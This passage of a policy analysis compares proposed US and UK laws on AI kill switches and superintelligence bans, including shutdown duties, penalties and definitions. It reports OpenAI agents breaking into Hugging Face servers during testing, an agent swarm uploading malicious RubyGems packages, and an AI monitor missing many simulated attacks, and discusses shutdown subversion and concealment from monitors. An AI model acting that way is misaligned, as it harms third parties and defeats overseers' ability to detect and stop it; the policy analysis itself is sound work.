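- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
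- It pursued a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

Under the bill, shutdown resistance is a reason for government action, whereas the Declaration would forbid designs that make it possible. An official could act on a single incident without proving anything about the developer's intentions, but only after the incident had happened. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power could apply before any harm occurred and while a model was still in training.

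Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and that Homeland Security would have no direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which inspectors would then check. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

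The maximum civil penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earned $500 million a year from a system would take in about $1.4 million a day, so it would lose far more by defying an order than by obeying it. If the system earned more than about $7.3 billion a year, its daily revenue would exceed $20 million, and the fine alone might not deter the company. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably matter more to a company of that size.

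An exemption for technical defects could undermine the requirement for a working switch. A violation caused by a defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed during an emergency might therefore avoid a penalty by repairing it several weeks later.

As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January; otherwise, he would have to introduce it again. House Democrats had just elected him chair of their caucus, which will give him more influence over the next House's agenda.

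### Objections to the federal bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, thinks it very unlikely that officials could use such a power immediately against a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also said that companies might do the minimum the rules required and stop competing on safety. His point about speed is persuasive, because the secretary would have to establish what had happened and consult two other officials before issuing an order, while an agent could do its damage in minutes. The power would be more useful against a company that knew about a problem and refused to act.

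The risk of a minimum standard depends on what companies would do without one. A supporter quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office noted that no law currently guarantees that the makers of the most powerful models can shut them down. Companies can still exceed a legal minimum, and customers may pay for better controls, as MuleSoft evidently expects.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the concern that an ordered shutdown would interrupt businesses that depend on the model. The bill partly addresses this by requiring proportionate orders and asking the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. Businesses would still need a second supplier or a way to work without AI, because even a justified shutdown could come with little warning.

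The draft of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in therefore cannot have prompted the original text, though Reason also reported concerns that the bill was a hasty reaction to that single incident. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after the disclosure, and the break-in probably helped it attract attention.

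### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 19 July, a security alert at OpenAI led the company to begin halting the tests its agents were running in. OpenAI traced the attack to those agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and gained access to parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or customer data. It quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed some large training runs. Longer pauses followed later in the summer.

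OpenAI could have stopped its tests at any point during the attack, but didn't until eight days after it began, because the people able to stop the agents did not understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some compromised login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

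Broadband Breakfast points out two reasons the AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not sell, and the attack began during a structured test, which the bill excludes. A lawyer could argue that the break-in took place outside the test, since Hugging Face was not part of it and the bill defines red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) as testing in a controlled environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Congress could remove the doubt by excluding only events that stay within the test's boundaries.

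Even if the bill had applied, its reporting deadline would have come too late. A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so OpenAI could have waited until 4 August, 22 days after the attack ended. SB 1047 allowed 72 hours for serious safety incidents. It also placed duties on developers before they began training, so it could have covered an unreleased model. Its requirement to write down shutdown conditions in advance might have helped staff recognise the warning signs. But the 72 hours would still have started only when the company learned of the incident or had good reason to believe one had occurred.

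An off-switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company has had the chance to improve its monitoring using lessons from this incident, and the next one may look different. The Stop Rogue AI Act, another proposed federal bill, would have the government's standards institute develop ways to discover agents, track them and verify who built them. These methods could help find whoever can stop an attack sooner.

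Automated monitors still miss many attacks. Anthropic tested its monitor on 40 simulated attacks, running it ten times on each, according to Axios. The monitor caught 8 attacks every time and 12 only some of the time, and it never caught the other 20. METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found further weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

Operators also have to decide how much suspicion justifies a shutdown. Suppose that pausing a group of agents costs $10,000 and that letting a real attack continue would cost $10 million. Pausing makes financial sense whenever the chance of an attack exceeds

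10,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

If stopping every instance of a popular model cost $5 million, the same calculation would require a 50% chance. Operators should therefore be able to stop small groups of agents on weak evidence, before the only remaining option is to shut down a service that thousands of businesses use. A law could require operators to practise this in unannounced drills, with an inspector measuring the time from the first sign of trouble until the last agent stops.

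## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it a crime to build some AI systems, while the AI Kill Switch Act would let a company build any system as long as someone could stop it. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the ban bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September (S. 5493 in the Senate). Sanders is the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

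The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also ban weaker systems with any of several "precursor" abilities, and pause development of the largest models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules for them.

### How the definition changed

The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The sponsors' press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, more narrowly describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", and it leaves out the phrase about easy modification.

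Suppose examiners test a model in 100 fields of mental work, and it equals human professionals in 45 and beats them in another 30. The earlier definition covers this model because it matches or exceeds professionals in 75 fields, which is surely a broad range, but the later definition does not because the model beats them in only 30.

The change could determine whether the ban applies to a product already on the market. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people at most mental work. If Brockman was right, Astra probably met the 3 September definition. Under the later wording, OpenAI could argue that the ban does not cover Astra because the model equals people but does not exceed them.

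Neither description specifies which people the system has to outperform. Most adults cannot translate Finnish, read an X-ray or write a computer program, so a leading model may already outperform the average adult in most fields. It would have much further to go to outperform the best specialist in each.

The bill would also cover any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever its general ability, according to the bill text reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Nobody could safely test for this directly, so a regulator would have to infer it from tests of separate skills, such as hacking or long-term planning. Combining the scores would raise the same problem as it does in tests of self-replication.

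### The precursors

The ban on precursors would apply much earlier in a system's development. Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill writing in Reason, reports that it names six precursors and defines the term broadly enough to include any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any of them. The ban includes deployment inside a company, so it could cover an internal model like the one mainly responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face.

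Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) together name five of the six. Each has a counterpart in the declarations, but the bill's version is usually broader.

| Precursor in the bill | Closest demand in the declarations | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development | Ban on self-improvement (Beijing statement and Pro-Human Declaration) | The bill also covers AI that speeds up human researchers |
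| Modifying its own functions | The same ban | Under the bill, the change need not be an improvement |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | Beijing red line on cyberattacks | The Beijing line covers only seriously damaging attacks that a system carries out autonomously |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Beijing red line on weapons of mass destruction | The Pro-Human Declaration covers only control of such weapons |
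| Deceiving humans | Beijing red line on deception | The Beijing line covers only consistently misleading designers or regulators |

The sixth may be the ability to resist shutdown. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said it would ban systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Self-replication, which the Beijing statement and the Declaration would both forbid, is not among the five.

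The Declaration's clause on reckless architectures left open whether a developer's intentions matter. The bill would ban a system for what it can do, whether or not anyone meant to give it that ability. A coding agent that rewrote its own instructions could be illegal, even if its developer only wanted it to stop repeating a mistake.

The sponsors' section-by-section summary makes the bill sound milder. According to Stan, the summary describes self-modification as a warning sign, which suggests closer inspection rather than a ban. A company that read only the summary might not realise it was breaking the law.

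### The pause and what would end it

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations and would start as soon as the bill became law. It would cover development, so companies could presumably keep selling finished models unless those models had a precursor ability. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

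The threshold is low by current standards. At the speed of the chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the computing would cost

7,000,000 × $2 = $14 million.

California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that took ten times as many operations to train and cost more than $100 million. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations, and the number is probably much higher now. The pause would therefore affect many companies besides the few leading ones.

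It would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. This is close to the "pre-development review" in the Pro-Human Declaration, but the bill names the reviewer.

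New agencies can take years to get started. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. It opened a year later, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013 because Republican senators who wanted to limit its powers had blocked every nominee. Senators who opposed AI could prolong the pause by blocking nominees too. A president who opposed the pause might quickly fill the department with people who wanted weak rules. The condition is easier to verify than a "broad scientific consensus", but officials could meet it without making any system safer.

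### A ban with no lifting condition

The bill sets a condition for lifting its pause, but its ban on superintelligence is permanent. The Statement on Superintelligence and the Pro-Human Declaration would both allow superintelligence once scientists and the public had accepted it. Sanders had used the Statement's conditional wording six months earlier. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill he introduced in March, quotes it with both conditions.

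A permanent ban avoids the hardest questions about the Statement, which are how to measure a consensus and how many voters amount to strong public buy-in. It also partly answers Dean Ball, who objected to the Statement's safety condition, not to a permanent ban. Congress could still repeal the law, so "permanent" means only that the ban has no built-in end.

The sponsors' argument about losing control of AI does not fully support a permanent ban. In a broadcast interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. By that description, a system that people could reliably control would not be superintelligence and would not need to be banned. But the bill defines superintelligence by ability, so a system that outperformed people in most fields would stay illegal even if researchers had shown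 that they could always stop it.

Some supporters may not want the ban to be permanent either. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", the Los Angeles Times reported.

### Prison, dissolution and recklessness

A person who violated or tried to circumvent the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces it to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

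The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison fits someone who sets out to build a superintelligence in secret better than it fits someone who violates the precursor ban. People build nuclear weapons deliberately, whereas a developer might discover only after training that a model could help design a weapon.

The criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations, as Reason points out. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if he knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway. For example, a driver who overtakes on a blind bend is reckless even if he hopes the road is clear.

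Every developer of a large model takes some risk of this kind. Suppose that a company puts the chance of each of the six precursors appearing in its next model at 5%, and that the chances are independent. The chance that the finished model has at least one is

1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

The abilities tend to appear together in practice, which would lower the figure, but it could still be well above 5%. A prosecutor might call that a substantial risk. The company would answer that it had tested the model throughout training and stopped when it found something, and a jury would decide whether that was enough.

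Recklessness is probably the right standard for a ban on superintelligence. No company says it wants to build a machine that will overthrow the government, so a law that required intent would almost never apply. The danger the sponsors describe comes from people who know the risk and go ahead anyway. The standard is harder to defend when applied to an engineer who worked on one part of a model and had no access to the safety tests. A fair law would also protect a developer who reported an unexpected ability and removed it under the department's supervision, because otherwise the developer's staff would have a strong reason not to look for such abilities.

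Forced dissolution may be too severe to use against a large company. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice. The firm collapsed, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Prosecutors became more reluctant to charge big companies after the collapse, and they would have even more reason to hesitate if a technology company ran much of the country's email and cloud computing. Large fines or an order to delete a model would be easier to impose, and so might deter more.

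### Would it outlaw models already in use?

Reason's main objection is that the bill would criminalise current models because of what later ones might do. The best evidence for this comes from the sponsors' own press release of 23 September, in which they claim that AI models can hack into computers, create new viruses and "automate research to build smarter AI". Hacking and automating AI research are both listed precursors, and creating viruses comes close to another, help with biological weapons. If the sponsors' claims are right, companies that run such models would be breaking the law as soon as the ban took effect.

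The companies might dispute this for AI research. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports the claim that AI "greatly" accelerates research, but not the claim that it can do the most important work without people. Reason replies that "automate" needs no adverb such as "greatly". That is true, but a court would have to decide whether the word means automating the whole research process or any part of it. If it means any part, even simple programs that try out different training settings overnight, which researchers have used for well over a decade, would be illegal.

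The same problem is clearer in the ban on deception. Pluribus, a poker program that beat professional players in 2019, deceives humans in the ordinary sense of the word when it bluffs, but it can only play poker. The Beijing scientists avoided this problem by limiting their red line to deceiving designers and regulators about dangerous abilities.

Someone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of the listed abilities would have an illegal system on a home computer. The bill's sponsors may want such copies deleted, but police would then have to search private computers for them, and most of the people they found would be hobbyists and students.

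The sponsors accept part of this criticism. Casar says the bill would "immediately halt" some dangerous abilities. He has described one of them as AI that develops new AI "instead of humans", and in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* he said it was critical that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. A ban on either would be much narrower than a ban on anything that greatly accelerates research. If the sponsors want only the narrower ban, they could put Casar's words in the bill.

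### Vague terms in a criminal law

Under the US Constitution, a criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids and must not leave police and judges free to apply it as they like. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that presented "a serious potential risk" of injury. The Court objected that judges had to imagine a typical case of each crime and then guess how much risk was enough.

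A ban on any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence would require more guesswork than that. Judges could draw on centuries of burglaries and assaults, but nobody has ever built a superintelligence, and specialists disagree about which abilities lead to one. Better memory or the ability to plan could do so. A recklessness standard makes the problem worse, because a developer who cannot tell what the law forbids cannot easily judge the risk of breaking it.

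Instead of striking down the whole ban, a court could limit the offence to the six listed characteristics and ignore the general phrase. The Supreme Court did something similar in 2010 when it limited a vague fraud law to bribes and kickbacks. The narrower ban would still contain vague words such as "greatly", "deceive" and "uplift", which Roll Call quotes from the provision on weapons. According to Reason, the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it.

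Congress could direct the department to turn each precursor into a published test with a pass mark, so that developers would know before release whether a model was legal. The rules would take time to write, and until they existed the government would have to either enforce vague terms or not enforce the ban at all. It would make sense to delay criminal penalties for precursors until the tests were ready and rely on the pause in the meantime.

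### The power of one department

The department would write the rules, grant charters, approve models, monitor them at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. A company that lost its charter could no longer build or sell advanced AI, so officials could ruin it without a criminal trial. They might favour companies they liked, or those that had supported the president.

The sponsors reply that other industries already have such rules. Casar said that cutting-edge AI was less regulated than "the average food truck", and that AI was the only industry in which companies set limits according to their own tolerance for risk. A board of AI experts would give the department independent scientific advice.

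The reply is convincing on whether AI needs a regulator, since the US Food and Drug Administration also writes rules and then decides which products meet them. It is less convincing on how to design one, because an advisory board cannot overrule a secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members, with no more than three allowed from the same party. A similar commission would be harder for one president to control, though it might also be slower.

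The department could just as easily be too weak. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". If the bill became law during his term, he would choose the department's secretary, and federal prosecutors who answer to him would decide whether to charge anyone. In 2025 his administration tried to dismiss most of the staff of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, even though Congress had not abolished it. A permanent ban might therefore have little effect for years, even if the law did not change.

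### Rivals abroad

An American law cannot stop a laboratory in another country from building superintelligence. Trump told the General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory US pause unless there is an international agreement.

Under the bill, the new department would work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, and the government would also use export controls to keep others from building it. Sanders compared the task to the nuclear arms control that Ronald Reagan, whom he called an "arch-conservative", negotiated with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

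Their main achievement, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, shows that bitter rivals can give up valuable weapons. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. But the United States had begun to deploy its missiles in Europe four years earlier and gave them up only in exchange for Soviet ones. Under the bill, American companies would stop first, and the government would negotiate afterwards. A closer parallel would be a law whose pause took effect when China accepted a similar pause.

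Sanders could reply, as Aguirre did in New Orleans, that nobody gains by building a superintelligence first. That argument does not apply to the pause, which would also stop work on useful models that are probably controllable. In a long pause, the country could lose its lead in those models and, with it, some of its influence in negotiations.

Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, wants a deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, that each side can verify and enforce. He credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously, but did not endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach".

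### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. Under that bill, the government would evaluate AI systems before restricting them. The Department of Energy would set up a programme to test advanced AI systems, and a developer that deployed one without complying with the programme would pay at least $1 million a day.

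Their definition of superintelligence is also harder to meet. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a system would have to match or outperform people in most fields, work for long stretches without supervision, and potentially be able to rewrite itself to escape human control. The Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw any system that can modify its own functions, whether or not it has the other features.

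Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, officials would test for dangerous abilities and use the results to draw up a plan for permanent oversight, including proposals for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing. The programme would run for seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to BillTrack50. The bill does not make any ability a crime. Congress would have test results before it decided what to forbid, which is an advantage for anyone who worries about vague criminal law.

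The restriction applies only to deployment, so it would do little about a dangerous model that a company used only for its own research. Testing may also take too long. A few years of evaluation would be sensible if superintelligence were ten years away, but if it were two years away, Congress might receive the plan too late. The daily fine might not deter a large company. One that earned $10 billion a year from a model would take in about $27 million a day, so a fine near the minimum would be less than 4% of that revenue.

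The two bills could work together, with the Energy Department's tests supplying the measured limits that the precursor ban lacks while a pause kept companies from training much stronger models. But by June 2026 the Senate had done little with the earlier bill beyond sending it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and had not debated it on the floor.

### After the midterms: a narrower bill

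The Sanders–Casar bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Its sponsors said in September that it should be a top priority for Democrats if they won back the House and Senate in the November midterms. Even then, it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and either the signature of a president who opposes it or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

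Casar has since suggested starting with a narrower bill. The day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic in early November, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). According to Reason, he said in an interview for the podcast *Machine Gods*, released on 11 November, that a "skinny bill" on RSI would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans.

This proposal is narrower than the Act and would also be temporary, judging by Casar's remark that self-improvement could not go on "unabated" until there was better control of the situation. The condition for lifting the moratorium is so far very loose. Someone would have to decide what counts as better control and who certifies it, questions that the permanent ban on superintelligence had avoided.

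When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred to the existing bill, which doesn't define superintelligence. He would therefore have to choose between the bill's broad wording and his own narrower description, AI that replaces humans in developing new AI. The broad wording could make Anthropic's current research illegal and would probably lose him the Republican support he hopes for. His narrower description would allow that research as long as people supervised it, even if only nominally. It would be easier to check compliance with a rule requiring a named person's informed approval before a large training run starts than with either version of the ban.

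Hawley might be a natural partner in banning AI self-improvement, since his definition of superintelligence mentions systems that modify themselves to escape control. But he has asked for testing first, and a ban would impose the restriction before the results were known.

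## The superintelligence bill and the kill-switch amendment in the British Parliament

ControlAI backs two proposals in the British Parliament. One would give ministers a kill-switch power over data centres and the AI systems in them, and the other would ban superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put the kill-switch power to the House of Commons in May 2026 and the ban in September, and the government rejected both.

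### The kill-switch amendment

Sobel proposed the kill switch as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that tightens security rules for essential services such as hospitals and water companies and extends them to data centres. A government with a majority can nearly always pass its own bills, so an amendment to one has a good chance of becoming law if ministers accept it. Seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of Plaid Cymru and one independent co-sponsored the amendment.

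UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed ministers to create, by regulation, a power to shut down a data centre or a particular AI system in one. They could use it if they had reasonable grounds to believe all of the following:

- Something had compromised a computer network relevant to the bill.
- An AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, whether or not it acted autonomously.
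- The compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, a significant loss of national security capability, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The data centre also had to be making the AI system available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in Britain, which excludes models still in training and those a company keeps for its own staff. Miotti of ControlAI claimed that the power would help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligence "on UK soil", according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. But under the wording, the government could use the power only if the developer had already released the system and it had already compromised a network. The power probably wouldn't have covered the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible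 for the July break-in at Hugging Face either.

Data centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure channel open to the minister and hold regular drills. Neglecting these duties would have been an offence. After a shutdown, an operator could not have reopened until it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

The main safeguard was Parliament. Within seven days of an order, the minister would have had to publish the reasons in a report to both Houses and try to arrange a debate. If officials stepped in themselves, for example by closing a building, because they believed an operator was neglecting its duties, the operator could have gone to the High Court, which could have cancelled or changed the requirements and awarded compensation. An operator that had only received a shutdown order would have had to seek judicial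 review, the ordinary way to challenge a minister's decision, in which courts rarely award damages.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that the amendment could have provided the first legal definition of superintelligence anywhere. The amendment mentioned AI that can "escape human oversight, and upend international stability" only in a list of dangers for ministers to cover in a report every six months, and it did not forbid anyone to build such a system.

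The Commons passed the bill on 16 June, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The bill evidently did not include the kill-switch power, because Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed it again in the House of Lords. He called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

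### The government's refusal

The government rejected the proposal in September. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere (Mondaq, 2026).

This is correct for systems abroad. Suppose 1,000 agents attack British hospitals, and 50 of them run in British data centres. A minister could stop those 50, but the other 950 would carry on and could perhaps rent more servers in another country within minutes. If all 1,000 ran in the United States, the minister could only ask the company or the American government for help. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* concludes that a kill switch can work only if countries agree on when and how to use it.

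That conclusion goes too far, because if the whole attack came from one British data centre, an order could end it without anyone else's agreement. The amendment was meant for emergencies of this kind, and it would not have blocked public access to AI or tried to prevent development abroad. Miotti similarly argued that Britain is "not truly sovereign on AI" if it cannot stop a threat on its own soil. The sponsors needed to show only that the switch would work in enough emergencies to justify the cost of the equipment and drills.

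Nobody has published an estimate of how many that would be. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, points out that Britain has no developer of leading general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones. Some of these models run in British data centres, but a company can often move the work elsewhere. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported the power but told ITPro that it would solve only half the problem, because foreign suppliers already have an effective kill switch over British infrastructure. His company would gain if customers left those suppliers, though the dependence he describes is real.

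In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive of the software company ThoughtSpot argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting them all down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. He also argues that no emergency power would have prevented this year's incidents. In May, for instance, RubyGems, a public library of software components, received more than 2,000 malicious packages, and researchers later attributed the uploads to a swarm of OpenAI agents. He would instead like companies to know which passwords and networks each agent can reach and to be able to withdraw its access to one system at a time.

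His advice is sensible for companies, but there is still a case for a power of last resort. The amendment would have let a minister shut down a single AI system and leave the rest of the data centre running. An emergency power is also meant to shorten an incident, not prevent it. But the RubyGems case shows that the power would be useless until officials knew which system was responsible.

The government could have given a better reason for opposing the amendment. The bill, as introduced in November 2025, would already let ministers direct regulated organisations to take specific steps, such as isolating a high-risk system, when national security is under threat. The amendment would mainly have added preparation for a shutdown, which matters because an operator that has never practised one may take hours to carry it out. Preparation also creates a risk, because an attacker who forged a minister's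 order could switch off a data centre.

### What the Lords added instead

On 12 October the government announced that it would explore ways to strengthen the bill against AI risks, including the reporting of near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled its own amendment on AI incidents a week later, and that detailed rules would follow after consultation.

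Smith, who opposes the new clause, says it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. A foreign developer could come under the rules as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model. If she is right, the government accepts that British law can influence systems abroad, which weakens its argument against the kill switch. But sanctions work differently from a kill switch. They can persuade a company that wants British customers to comply, but they cannot stop an attack within the hour or deter a criminal who runs an open-weight model.

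The Lords added provisions on AI agents to the bill, and MPs debated them in late November. Miller's *Cyber security* describes a clause that lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller, whose company sells AI security, notes that reporting a near miss would still be voluntary.

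TechRadar's November article describes the kill-switch proposal as "gone". The bill had still not passed on 1 December, but the two Houses were by then settling their differences over it, a stage at which it is hard to add a power that neither has adopted. Ministers will therefore probably be able to find out why an agent went wrong, but will have no new power designed to stop one.

### A ban defined by effect

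Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI drafted and published, on 8 September. The bill defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state, whereas the American bill defines it mainly by how its abilities compare with people's. A system would qualify if it could seriously damage national security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Those authorities are the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police.

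This is difficult to apply before the harm occurs. Officials could not safely let a system try to subvert the real intelligence services, and a simulation would leave out many of the services' defences. The developer would know even less, because those defences are secret. A company could therefore build an illegal system with no way to find out that it was illegal.

Whether a model is legal would also depend as much on the state as on the model. Suppose a model can exploit a fault in the police's command network to break in and disable it. If the police repair the fault next month, the model may become legal although nobody has changed it. The same law would ban more models in a country with poorer security.

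The definition might also apply to existing tools. In November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take some services offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had enabled it. A prosecutor could argue that such a tool had made part of the government ineffective. The defence would reply that this was not "serious damage" to national security, a phrase the bill does not define.

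Supporters of the definition can point out that it avoids an unsettled argument about intelligence. In a January 2026 answer recorded in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government called the definition of superintelligence "the subject of ongoing debate". A definition by effect also excludes systems that excel at medicine or mathematics but don't threaten the state. Sobel, writing in PoliticsHome, wants ministers to treat superintelligence as a national security threat, which fits a definition based on damage to national security.

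Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 already defines a toxic chemical by its effect, as one that can cause death, permanent harm or temporary incapacity through its action on the body. Officials can apply this definition because scientists can measure toxicity in small samples, and the international treaty behind the Act also lists particular chemicals for inspectors to look for. A system that can overthrow a government cannot be tested in a small, safe sample, so the superintelligence bill depends much more on its own lists.

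### The precursors

The bill would restrict three kinds of precursor, and the Home Secretary could add to each.

| Precursor | What the bill names | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Designated suppliers must record who uses it, how much and for what |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers must take set precautions against "material" improvement |
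| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Nobody may pursue it |

In practice, prosecutors would mostly rely on these rules. A court could convict someone of facilitating the development of superintelligence without deciding whether a finished system met the definition, if the person had intentionally tried to make an AI system materially better at, for example, breaking into computers on its own. An improvement would be material if a specialist in testing AI would consider it a meaningful increase. Such an improvement is easier to prove than an ability to overthrow the state, but the test is vague for an offence that carries a life sentence.

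The rule on hacking could also hinder defensive security work. Anthropic gave selected companies access to its Mythos model after the model found thousands of security flaws, some unnoticed for years. Smith mentions that someone used OpenAI's tools in October to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. A model that is good at finding flaws is likely to be good at exploiting them too. Under the bill, a developer accused of deliberately improving that skill could not defend itself by showing that it meant to help defenders.

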